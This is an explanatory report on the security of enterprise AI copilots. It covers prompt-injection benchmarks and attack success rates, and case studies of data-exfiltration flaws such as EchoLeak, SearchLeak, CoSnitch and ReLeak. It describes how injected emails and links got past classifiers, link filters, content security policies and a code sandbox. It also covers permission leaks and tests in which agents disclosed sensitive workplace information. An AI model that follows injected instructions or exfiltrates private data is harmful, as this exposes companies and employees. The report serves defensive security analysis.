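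Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Fixed attacks beat Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%. These published results would have badly misled a company that used them to choose a defense. On a subset of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human testers, the search succeeded in 69% and the testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

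These figures don't measure how likely a company is to suffer an attack. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. In the tests of detectors, they also gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. The figures don't rank the defences either, because the team didn't test them all in the same way. The team still recommends detectors as a limited part of a wider defence, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Against more sophisticated attacks, a company needs enforced limits that hold even when the model is fooled.

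### How often do attacks succeed on current models?

The models in those tests are now more than a year old, and newer ones resist injection much better. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, placed attacks inside long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attack success rate was 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The label "k=5" on the results suggests five tries per test case.

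The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't show which is safer. But some differences are too large to be chance. Attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5. Although a security company has an interest in showing that attacks work, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the newer model is significantly more robust.

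Developers' own tests usually produce lower attack success rates. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect injection score matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and it means about one attack in 35 succeeded. It is best read as a rate for single attacks, not as the chance of resisting an attacker who keeps trying.

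Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's system card as showing that adaptive attackers with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% in coding tasks. The equivalent rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

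A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical desktop, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also reports that in a test of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded about 31% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards outside the model and 0.5% with them. A company that connects the same model to its own harness may not get those safeguards.

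Newer models aren't always more resistant to attack than their predecessors. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat. This means the share of attacks that worked rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Companies whose provider updates the model automatically would have received this change along with the improvements.

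The security company Gray Swan ran the largest public test, a competition in which attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. British and American government institutes and several developers helped design it. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. Each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average, so even one that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would probably have failed during the competition. Knowing that every model failed therefore doesn't tell a company much about its own risk.

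### What half a percent means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt to inject instructions into the invoice assistant has a 0.5% chance of success. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can make many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is about 50% for 138 attempts and 92% for 500. To keep the risk over 500 attempts below 1%, the manufacturer would need a model that fails no more than about once in 50,000 attempts.

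Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the true figure can be much lower or much higher. The next table compares the formula with three tests. The Opus 4.5 results come from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 results, reported by VentureBeat, are for a graphical desktop without safeguards. The Sonnet 4.6 results come from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

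| Model | Single-attempt rate | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | Up to 45 | 96.7% | 26% |

For both Opus models, the formula overestimates the risk, probably because the average success rate hides differences between tasks. Attacks can work on some tasks and not on others, so someone who has failed 50 times on one task has probably picked a hard one. In the invoice example, suppose each attempt had a 5% chance of success on one kind of task in ten and no chance on the other nine, which gives the same 0.5% average. An attacker who made 500 attempts on a single, randomly chosen task would then succeed about 10% of the time, not 92%. For a given average,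 such differences can only lower the chance of at least one success, provided that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

Attackers learn, and the Sonnet 4.6 result shows how much this can matter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian started with emails from their paired set, which got the assistant to send an unauthorised message 0.67% of the time. They then had a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 write new emails and revise them after each failure, in up to three runs of 15 tries, which succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Much of the gain came before any feedback, because the original emails were a weak attack and the attacking model's first email already worked 61.4% of the time.

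The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacking model could see the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant to act directly when appropriate and never to ask the user first. An attack also counted as successful if the assistant sent any unauthorised email, which is less serious than paying a false invoice. Even so, a company that had tested the assistant only on the original emails would have thought it very safe.

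Attempts on different companies aren't independent either, because many companies use the same models and an attack that works on one model often works on others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the emails that worked best against Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three other models, where the emails succeeded between 63% and 93% of the time. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50%.

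A company that watches for failed attacks can give attackers fewer chances to improve them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Logging helps least against an attack already refined elsewhere, because the first attempt against the company may succeed.

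## How has company data leaked through copilots?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published several ways of getting data out of Microsoft's copilots, usually by sending an email or a link to someone who used one. They reported the flaws to Microsoft, which fixed them, and no criminal is known to have used any of those described here. Copilot has also exposed data without an attacker, for instance by ignoring confidentiality labels, but the attacks described here all began with text from a stranger.

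### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attacker only had to email an employee, and the email could come from any sender. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved it along with the employer's own material. The model then followed the instructions in the email.

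Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open the message, although somebody must use Copilot. Everything in the prompt could leak, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, files and Teams chats. In an example from Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, an employee asks about earnings reports, which puts company figures in the same prompt as the attacker's email.

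Microsoft had several defences, and Ravia's team got past them all. A classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions let the email through. A filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers missed some. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email, but the attacker's instructions could stop it from citing that email.

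The last defence was a content security policy, which tells the browser where a web page may load images from. The browser enforced the policy, but one of the allowed addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Copilot could therefore include in its answer an image whose address contained company data. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

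Copilot had two security boundaries, the user's permissions and the edge of the Microsoft 365 service. The permissions worked, since Copilot fetched only data the employee could open, but that included the data the attacker wanted. The service boundary failed because of a fairly ordinary web-security mistake.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. It told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported no evidence of exploitation. As far as Ravia's team knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

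### The lethal trifecta

In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an example of the "lethal trifecta": a system can reach private data, reads content that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Willison expects the same kind of theft wherever all three conditions are present.

Ravia prefers a new term, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text leads a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the attacker's email to a low-privilege program that reaches protected resources through a more privileged one, which is much the same as Hardy's confused deputy. Willison sees no need for the new term, because models have never been able to take account of where their text came from.

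Willison is right that the problem is old, but Ravia's definition suggests defending against it by controlling what outside text can be combined with. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, recommends stricter content security policies and access control based on where data came from.

The manufacturer's invoice assistant has two of Willison's three ingredients, since it reads strangers' emails and can look up suppliers' bank details. Payment references could provide the third, a way to send data out. The assistant can't write to anyone, but it fills in the reference on each payment draft, and the payee will see it. If an accounts employee released a small payment to an attacker, the reference could contain another supplier's account number. Stealing data this way would be slow, but a designer could easily overlook the risk.

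### SearchLeak

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attack required an employee to click a link that led to a genuine Microsoft address, so anti-phishing filters had no basis for blocking it, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Copilot treated text in the link as instructions and searched the employee's mailbox and files.

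*SearchLeak*, Varonis's own report (Taler, 2026), lists emails, meeting details and sign-in codes among the data at risk. Expert Insights adds salary information and password-reset links. An attacker with a reset link or a sign-in code might have been able to get into accounts that Copilot could not reach.

As in EchoLeak, both the model and the software around it failed. The model followed instructions in text it should have treated only as a search term. A safeguard on Copilot's answers took effect too late to stop an image from loading, and the content security policy allowed Bing, which, like the Microsoft service used in EchoLeak, would fetch outside addresses.

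Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis described the attack. Microsoft states in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers don't need to do anything, and that nobody has exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none", according to Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

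Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical" on its own scale but scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it at 7.5 (high). TechRadar wrongly reported that Microsoft had rated it "10/10 critical".

Microsoft and the NVD gave different answers to only one of the scoring questions, whether the victim has to do anything. Microsoft answered yes, while the NVD answered no, as the change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the database record, shows. For a flaw of this type, the CVSS score is the sum of an impact figure and an exploitability figure, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact figure is 3.595 in both cases. Exploitability is 4.573 × *u*, where *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 if not:

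- Microsoft: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.
- NVD: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft scored SearchLeak lower than the NVD did, which fits the published attack better because it needed a click. EchoLeak needed only an unopened email, and Microsoft gave it 9.3, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The NVD gave EchoLeak 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which is the same score it gave SearchLeak. A security team that relied on the NVD's scores would therefore see no difference in severity between the two attacks.

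### CoSnitch

Varonis also found flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes Reprompt, a flaw from January 2026 that let attackers take personal details and parts of the chat history. In August, Varonis published a more serious flaw, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301 in the public catalogue of security flaws).

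CoSnitch also began with a click on a link, which made Copilot run the attacker's instructions without asking the user to confirm. The attacker could then reach what the victim had shared with Copilot during their sessions. If the victim had connected other services to Copilot, the attacker could also reach data in those. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists passwords in Gmail messages, files in Google Drive and calendar entries.

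The researchers also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instructions would remain even if the victim changed the password, ended all sessions and re-enrolled the device, which are common steps after an account compromise. The attacker's text could therefore still have appeared in later prompts.

Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and fixed it on its servers on 18 August 2026. TechRadar could not establish what Microsoft had changed. ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Varonis found no evidence of abuse and that Microsoft said the flaw did not affect enterprise customers. A company could still have been exposed if its staff had connected a personal Copilot to accounts containing work files. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click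 Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a government alert, advises users to disconnect applications they don't need and to check Copilot's memory for suspicious entries.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and its researchers later studied Microsoft 365 Copilot again. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak*. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that Copilot fetched when the recipient asked it an ordinary work question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the data got out.

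One way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot was an image whose address contained confidential data. Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server. Another was a document that Copilot saved for the employee, with a link that also contained data. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's background processing followed the link between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, and nobody had to open the document, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

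The third was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an isolated sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, but the researchers got a program to send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

The table sets out the five flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot by how the attacker's text got in and how the data got out.

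| Flaw | CVE number | Attacker's text | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Email | Image, through Teams | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Link | Image, through Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-78501 | Email | Code interpreter | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-124132 | Email | Saved document | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-124115 | Email | Image, through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

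Cato's researchers built the ReLeak attacks to test Copilot, reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and published them after the last fix. Cato knows of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Some coverage makes ReLeak sound like a crime, such as Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), which has a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

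### Why closing one exit is not enough

Companies buy copilots to search their private data, and they can't stop outsiders from emailing them. Cutting off a copilot's access to either the data or the email would make it much less useful. Blocking the routes by which data can leave barely affects users, so it is the natural fix. Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak blocked the three routes that Cato had reported, but the model could still follow instructions in an email, and Copilot could still reach the same data. An attacker who found another route out could reuse the rest of the attack.

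Fixing one way of leaking data through a service evidently doesn't close off all the others. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by early June 2026, but by 20 August Cato had reported another way to get data out through Bing.

New features also add ways for data to leak. A copilot that loads images, saves documents and runs code has many more ways to contact an outside server than one that only displays text, and an attacker needs only one that works. The saved-document flaw is especially hard to guard against because the request came from a different Microsoft service after the conversation had ended. To find every such route, Microsoft would have to check both Copilot and everything that later processes its output.

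*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reports that a malicious document let an attacker converse live with a victim's Copilot, choosing each request after reading the last answer. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar failure in Cowork that exposed Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

Limits on outbound network traffic can block many routes for leaking data at once, but a customer's firewall would have done little against these flaws. When data left through Teams or Bing, the employee's browser connected only to Microsoft. The saved document's link did not involve the employee's computer.

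After SearchLeak, Varonis recommended reviewing which permitted addresses will fetch outside content, and sanitizing a copilot's answers as they appear rather than afterwards. A company that builds its own assistant can do both, but a Microsoft customer has to rely on Microsoft to do them.

### Is the problem specific to Microsoft?

EchoLeak was probably not an isolated case. Willison describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". In those attacks, too, the assistant put private data into a web address, and the data reached the attacker when someone followed the link. Ravia, whose employer sold protection against such attacks, also expected other assistants to be vulnerable if they accept text from outsiders.

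Flaws in Microsoft's products may be easier to find in public records than those in its competitors' products. When a provider fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and might never hear about it. Microsoft publishes advisories for such flaws anyway, and says it published the SearchLeak advisory for transparency.

At least five other advisories covered leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot between October 2025 and May 2026, with severity scores ranging from 5.3 in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) to 9.3 in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026). The number of advisories can't show whether Copilot is less safe than its competitors, because a high count could mean that a product is weak, that many people are testing it, or that its maker is unusually open about flaws.

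### Has there been too little progress?

Faisal quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" in the year after EchoLeak. There is a good case for this, since an email from a stranger could still take control of Copilot, and Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of the three attacks. Zenity Labs wrote that researchers had disclosed the same general route almost a year before EchoLeak, which would make it more than two years old by the time of ReLeak.

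Microsoft seems to have become faster at fixing flaws. According to Willison, Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft took about five months to fix it. Reprompt also took about five months, based on dates in The Next Web, and CoSnitch took about eight months. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw in ReLeak within about seven weeks of Cato's first report, and the other two ReLeak flaws within sixteen weeks. These are only a few cases, and some flaws are harder to fix than others.

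The researchers' methods have also improved. According to Pixel Magazine, Cato used AI agents to search Copilot systematically for weaknesses. Finding three new flaws therefore doesn't prove that Copilot was as easy to attack in 2026 as in 2025, because it might have become harder to attack while the search became more thorough. Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so the share of attempts that got data out of each version of Copilot would be a better measure than the number of successful demonstrations. Whether Copilot became harder to attack may not matter much to customers, since criminals can use AI agents too.

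The absence of known attacks is only partly reassuring, because attacks could have gone unnoticed. SiliconANGLE reported that EchoLeak gave no visible sign to users or administrators, so victims would have had little to report. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that CISA entered "none" for exploitation of EchoLeak on 14 June 2025, three days after the vulnerability was published, which left little time for evidence to emerge.

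Microsoft's statements about whether customers were affected are stronger evidence, because it runs the servers that the data passed through and could search their records once it knew what to look for. It made such a statement about EchoLeak. In Faisal's article on ReLeak, the subheading attributes the claim that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but the text attributes it to Cato, which can't see most customers' traffic.

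Quite possibly, nobody has ever used these flaws to steal data. Ordinary phishing still works and is easier for criminals, since it doesn't require knowing how Copilot handles images. Cato's criticism of the design would stand even if nobody had exploited the flaws. These particular flaws no longer pose much risk to a company using Copilot, but the company should assume there are other ways for data to leak that nobody has reported. It can't fix those on Microsoft's servers or do without email from outsiders, but it can control how much private data Copilot can reach.

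## What can a copilot read, and what stops it reading too much?

A copilot can expose private data without an attacker. An employee asks an ordinary question, the copilot's search finds a file the employee wasn't meant to see, and the answer repeats its contents. Whether this happens depends mostly on the company's file permissions and when the search checks them.

### How the search works

A company has too many files to fit in a prompt, so the harness searches an index (a catalogue prepared in advance) and adds only the best matches to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

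Microsoft indexes files for Microsoft 365 Copilot by both their words and their meaning. To index meaning, it turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for text with similar meanings. An employee can therefore search for an email without knowing how it was worded. If they ask for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, the search also looks for words such as "excited" and "amazed".

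A single index covers the text files that the whole organisation keeps in SharePoint, Microsoft's shared file store, and it can include payroll and legal files. Administrators can't switch the index off. They can exclude a particular site, but that also removes the site from ordinary search. For everything still indexed, a permission check has to keep one employee's search from returning another's files.

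### When to check permissions

SharePoint holds a list of who may open each document. A search index outside SharePoint doesn't have that list unless someone copies it across. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how the company's engineers did this for a customer with highly sensitive documents. When their program indexed a document, it also recorded which users and groups were allowed to open it. A search then returned only text that the person searching was allowed to read.

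This design's weakness is that the copied permissions go out of date. Suppose the manufacturer takes an engineer off a confidential project at nine in the morning, and the indexing program next runs at midnight. For 15 hours, the engineer can still get answers from the project's files. The customer accepted a delay of this kind. A company that needs a shorter delay can index more often or have SharePoint trigger a new run whenever permissions change.

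Group membership can go out of date in the same way. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Amazon's Bedrock service determines a user's groups from data it collected earlier. Someone who has just left the finance group would presumably keep that group's access until Bedrock next collects the data.

A permission check can also break down. If Azure AI Search can't evaluate permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*. Users temporarily can't search, but the failure doesn't expose files they aren't allowed to see.

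Some systems fetch the best matches first and then remove whatever the user isn't allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the easiest method to build and the weakest, because only the filter keeps forbidden passages from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

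A simple calculation makes that figure less surprising. If a search fetches ten passages at random and the employee may read 90% of the company's files, the chance that at least one passage is off limits is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Filtering out forbidden passages before they leave the database avoids this problem. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, such filtering cut leakage between customers sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

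Checking the finished answer is riskier still, since the model has already read the text. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed wording copied from protected documents. It eliminated the long verbatim passages they measured, but it let through facts that the model had paraphrased. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

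Letting a model decide who may read what is also unsafe. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a model-based filter on invented documents and roles, and the filter was right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple fixed filter did slightly better.

### Oversharing

Copilot uses the user's existing permissions, so it can also read files the user was given access to by mistake. Security teams call this *oversharing*, and Microsoft describes it as one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. Microsoft says the usual causes are configuration errors, such as sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and files whose permissions no longer match those of their site.

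In a TikTok sketch from December 2026, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter, and Copilot finds a restructuring plan and tells her that her job ends in February. The sketch is a joke, but Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a security company that sells monitoring for agents, says he has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). He gave no figures.

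Bargury argues that companies relied on friction to deter curious employees, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, writes that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and security came "through obscurity". An employee could probably have found the restructuring plan with an ordinary search, but only by suspecting that it existed and guessing a word in it. The woman in the sketch wasn't looking for it. Cosgrove is right that such mistakes predate the copilot, but they do more damage once everyone has a copilot to search for them.

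Opening a site to all staff is a worse form of oversharing than creating a link that works for anyone in the company. Microsoft adds a file shared by such a link only to the indexes of people who have opened the link, but a site open to all staff has no such limit. An administrator with years of old permissions to clean up should probably start with the sites.

Correcting the permissions is the proper fix, but it can take a long time. Meanwhile, an administrator can restrict a site to one group, which overrides earlier permissions and links, according to Microsoft. A weaker setting, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search, but anyone with permission can still open its files. Until recently, files on a hidden site could still turn up if the user had lately viewed, edited or shared them. They no longer will, according to *MC1427972*, a Microsoft notice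 to administrators.

### Labels and data-loss rules

A company can use sensitivity labels and data-loss rules to keep a file out of Copilot even when the person asking is allowed to read it. A *sensitivity label* is a marking such as "Confidential" attached to a file or an email, and it can also encrypt the contents. A *data-loss rule* controls how software handles certain content. For example, it can stop Copilot from using anything labelled "Confidential" in an answer.

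A label doesn't stop Copilot from reading a file unless the label encrypts the file or triggers a rule. If the label encrypts the file, Copilot can summarise it only for users who have the right to both view and extract its contents.

These controls have had several gaps:

- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that arrives from outside services through connectors, according to Microsoft.
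- In the 2025 preview of the data-loss rules, a blocked file could still appear among an answer's citations, as Microsoft acknowledged. A title like "Restructuring plan" gives a good deal away.
- Only in April 2026 did Microsoft begin applying label-based rules to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them, as Microsoft's *MC1234661* (2026) explains.
- A rule that looks for labels misses files that nobody labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let companies exclude such files from Cowork's answers if its software has already classified them as sensitive. It expects to release this in January 2027.

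Copilot also writes new files, which could lack the label of the material they summarise. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, a file Copilot generates has taken the highest label found in the data it used. Kusenberg, a consultant, had Copilot write a report about an invented acquisition, and the report was labelled "Highly Confidential" without anyone choosing a label. This protection depends on the original label being right, because Copilot doesn't assess the new text.

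### The confidential-email fault

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even though companies had rules against it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed a "code issue". The fault affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and customers first reported it on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

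According to a log seen by The Stack, Microsoft first recorded the problem on 3 February and, within three hours, had identified the cause and begun deploying a fix. The first reports had come almost two weeks earlier, and the fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing" emails, which may be why hardly anyone noticed the alert until the press reported the fault two weeks later.

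Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

The first claim fits the known facts, because Copilot was showing users emails that they had written themselves. The second is harder to accept, because although the access controls held, the data-loss rules failed to keep Copilot from reading confidential emails that were open to its user. Once a confidential email is in a prompt, its contents can end up in a document that the user shares, or leave the company through an attack like EchoLeak. There is no evidence that either happened, though Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether information had leaked.

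Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called it surprising that Microsoft's testing missed the fault, since the Sent Items folder is an obvious place to look for confidential emails. The publication sent a labelled email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the contents. This reply shows that Copilot can reveal that a confidential email exists even when the rule works. Any company could run the same test regularly with one labelled message in each folder, which would have caught this fault.

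### The assistant's own records

An assistant also accumulates sensitive material. This includes chats that repeat passages from company files, documents that employees upload, the assistant's memory, and its standing instructions, or system prompts. The permissions on the original files don't automatically apply to material copied from them, so an employee who loses access to a folder may still have a chat that summarises its contents.

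The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant called Lilli, which more than 70% of its staff use. On 28 February 2026, the security startup CodeWall had its own AI agent attack Lilli without a login, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The agent found 22 interfaces that required no authentication, one of which was vulnerable to SQL injection. Within two hours, the agent had read and write access to the entire production database, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

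The permission checks in Lilli's search did not stop the agent, because it accessed the database behind the search directly. The security boundary that failed was an ordinary login requirement, and programmers have known for decades how to prevent that kind of database flaw. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*.

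The figures in the March 2026 reports came from CodeWall, including the best known, 46.5 million chat messages. CodeWall says Lilli launched in 2023 and handles at least 500,000 prompts a month. At 500,000 prompts a month, Lilli would have accumulated 26 to 38 million messages by the time of the attack, counting both prompts and replies. The true rate may well be higher, so 46.5 million is plausible.

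The figure of 728,000 files is more doubtful. The Stack described them as private files, but OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) refers to file *names*. This fits McKinsey's statement, reported by ig.technology, that the files themselves were stored separately and never at risk. However, Wharton also lists 3.68 million document chunks among the exposed data. A chunk is normally a passage copied from a document so that the assistant can search it, and storing the original separately does not protect the copy.

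McKinsey also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that anyone accessed client data or confidential client information. That does not rule out that the data was exposed, and Wharton reports that the chats covered client engagements. SmarterX describes the finding as no evidence of unauthorised access by anyone other than CodeWall, which fits the other reports better.

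The database also held 95 system prompts, which CodeWall's agent could have rewritten. An attacker with the same access could have read Lilli's records and also changed how it advised consultants across the firm, without changing its code.

An agent with memory may keep using a fact after someone has withdrawn it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested several defences against this in agent-memory systems. With no defence, the agents took an unsafe action 43.1% of the time. An instruction to disregard outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2%, since nothing in the prompt indicated which facts were outdated. A filter on the agent's output reduced it to 18.1%, even though the filter had the text of the withdrawn facts. As with company files, filtering worked best before the model had read anything. A filter in the memory store kept the withdrawn facts out of the prompt and prevented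 every unsafe action in 1,620 trials.

### Permission to read and reason to use

All these controls determine whether a user may read something or whether Copilot may process it at all, but not whether it is right to use that information for a particular purpose. For example, a personnel manager may be allowed to read an employee's medical notes, but a copilot shouldn't include them when the manager asks it to introduce that employee to a new team leader.

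In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. File permissions cover only a small part of these factors.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect these norms at work. It used 125 invented tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside partner. For each task, the agent searched simulated emails, chats and meeting records, which normally contained four items the recipient needed and four they should not receive. A second model judged what the agent had disclosed, and it agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

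| Model | Tasks where it disclosed something sensitive | Needed items it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least information that it should have withheld, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. The tested models that passed on more of the needed information also tended to disclose more that they should have withheld. Overall, the models were more likely to disclose such information to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more likely to disclose it to colleagues than to outsiders.

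GPT-5 disclosed more sensitive information when the user asked it to be thorough, and the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled when the user also listed sources to consult. People routinely make such requests without meaning to authorise any disclosure. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the share of tasks with a disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it then passed on only 81% of what the recipient needed. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models disclosed more. Fu and colleagues suggest that the smaller ones disclosed less partly because they missed the sensitive details.

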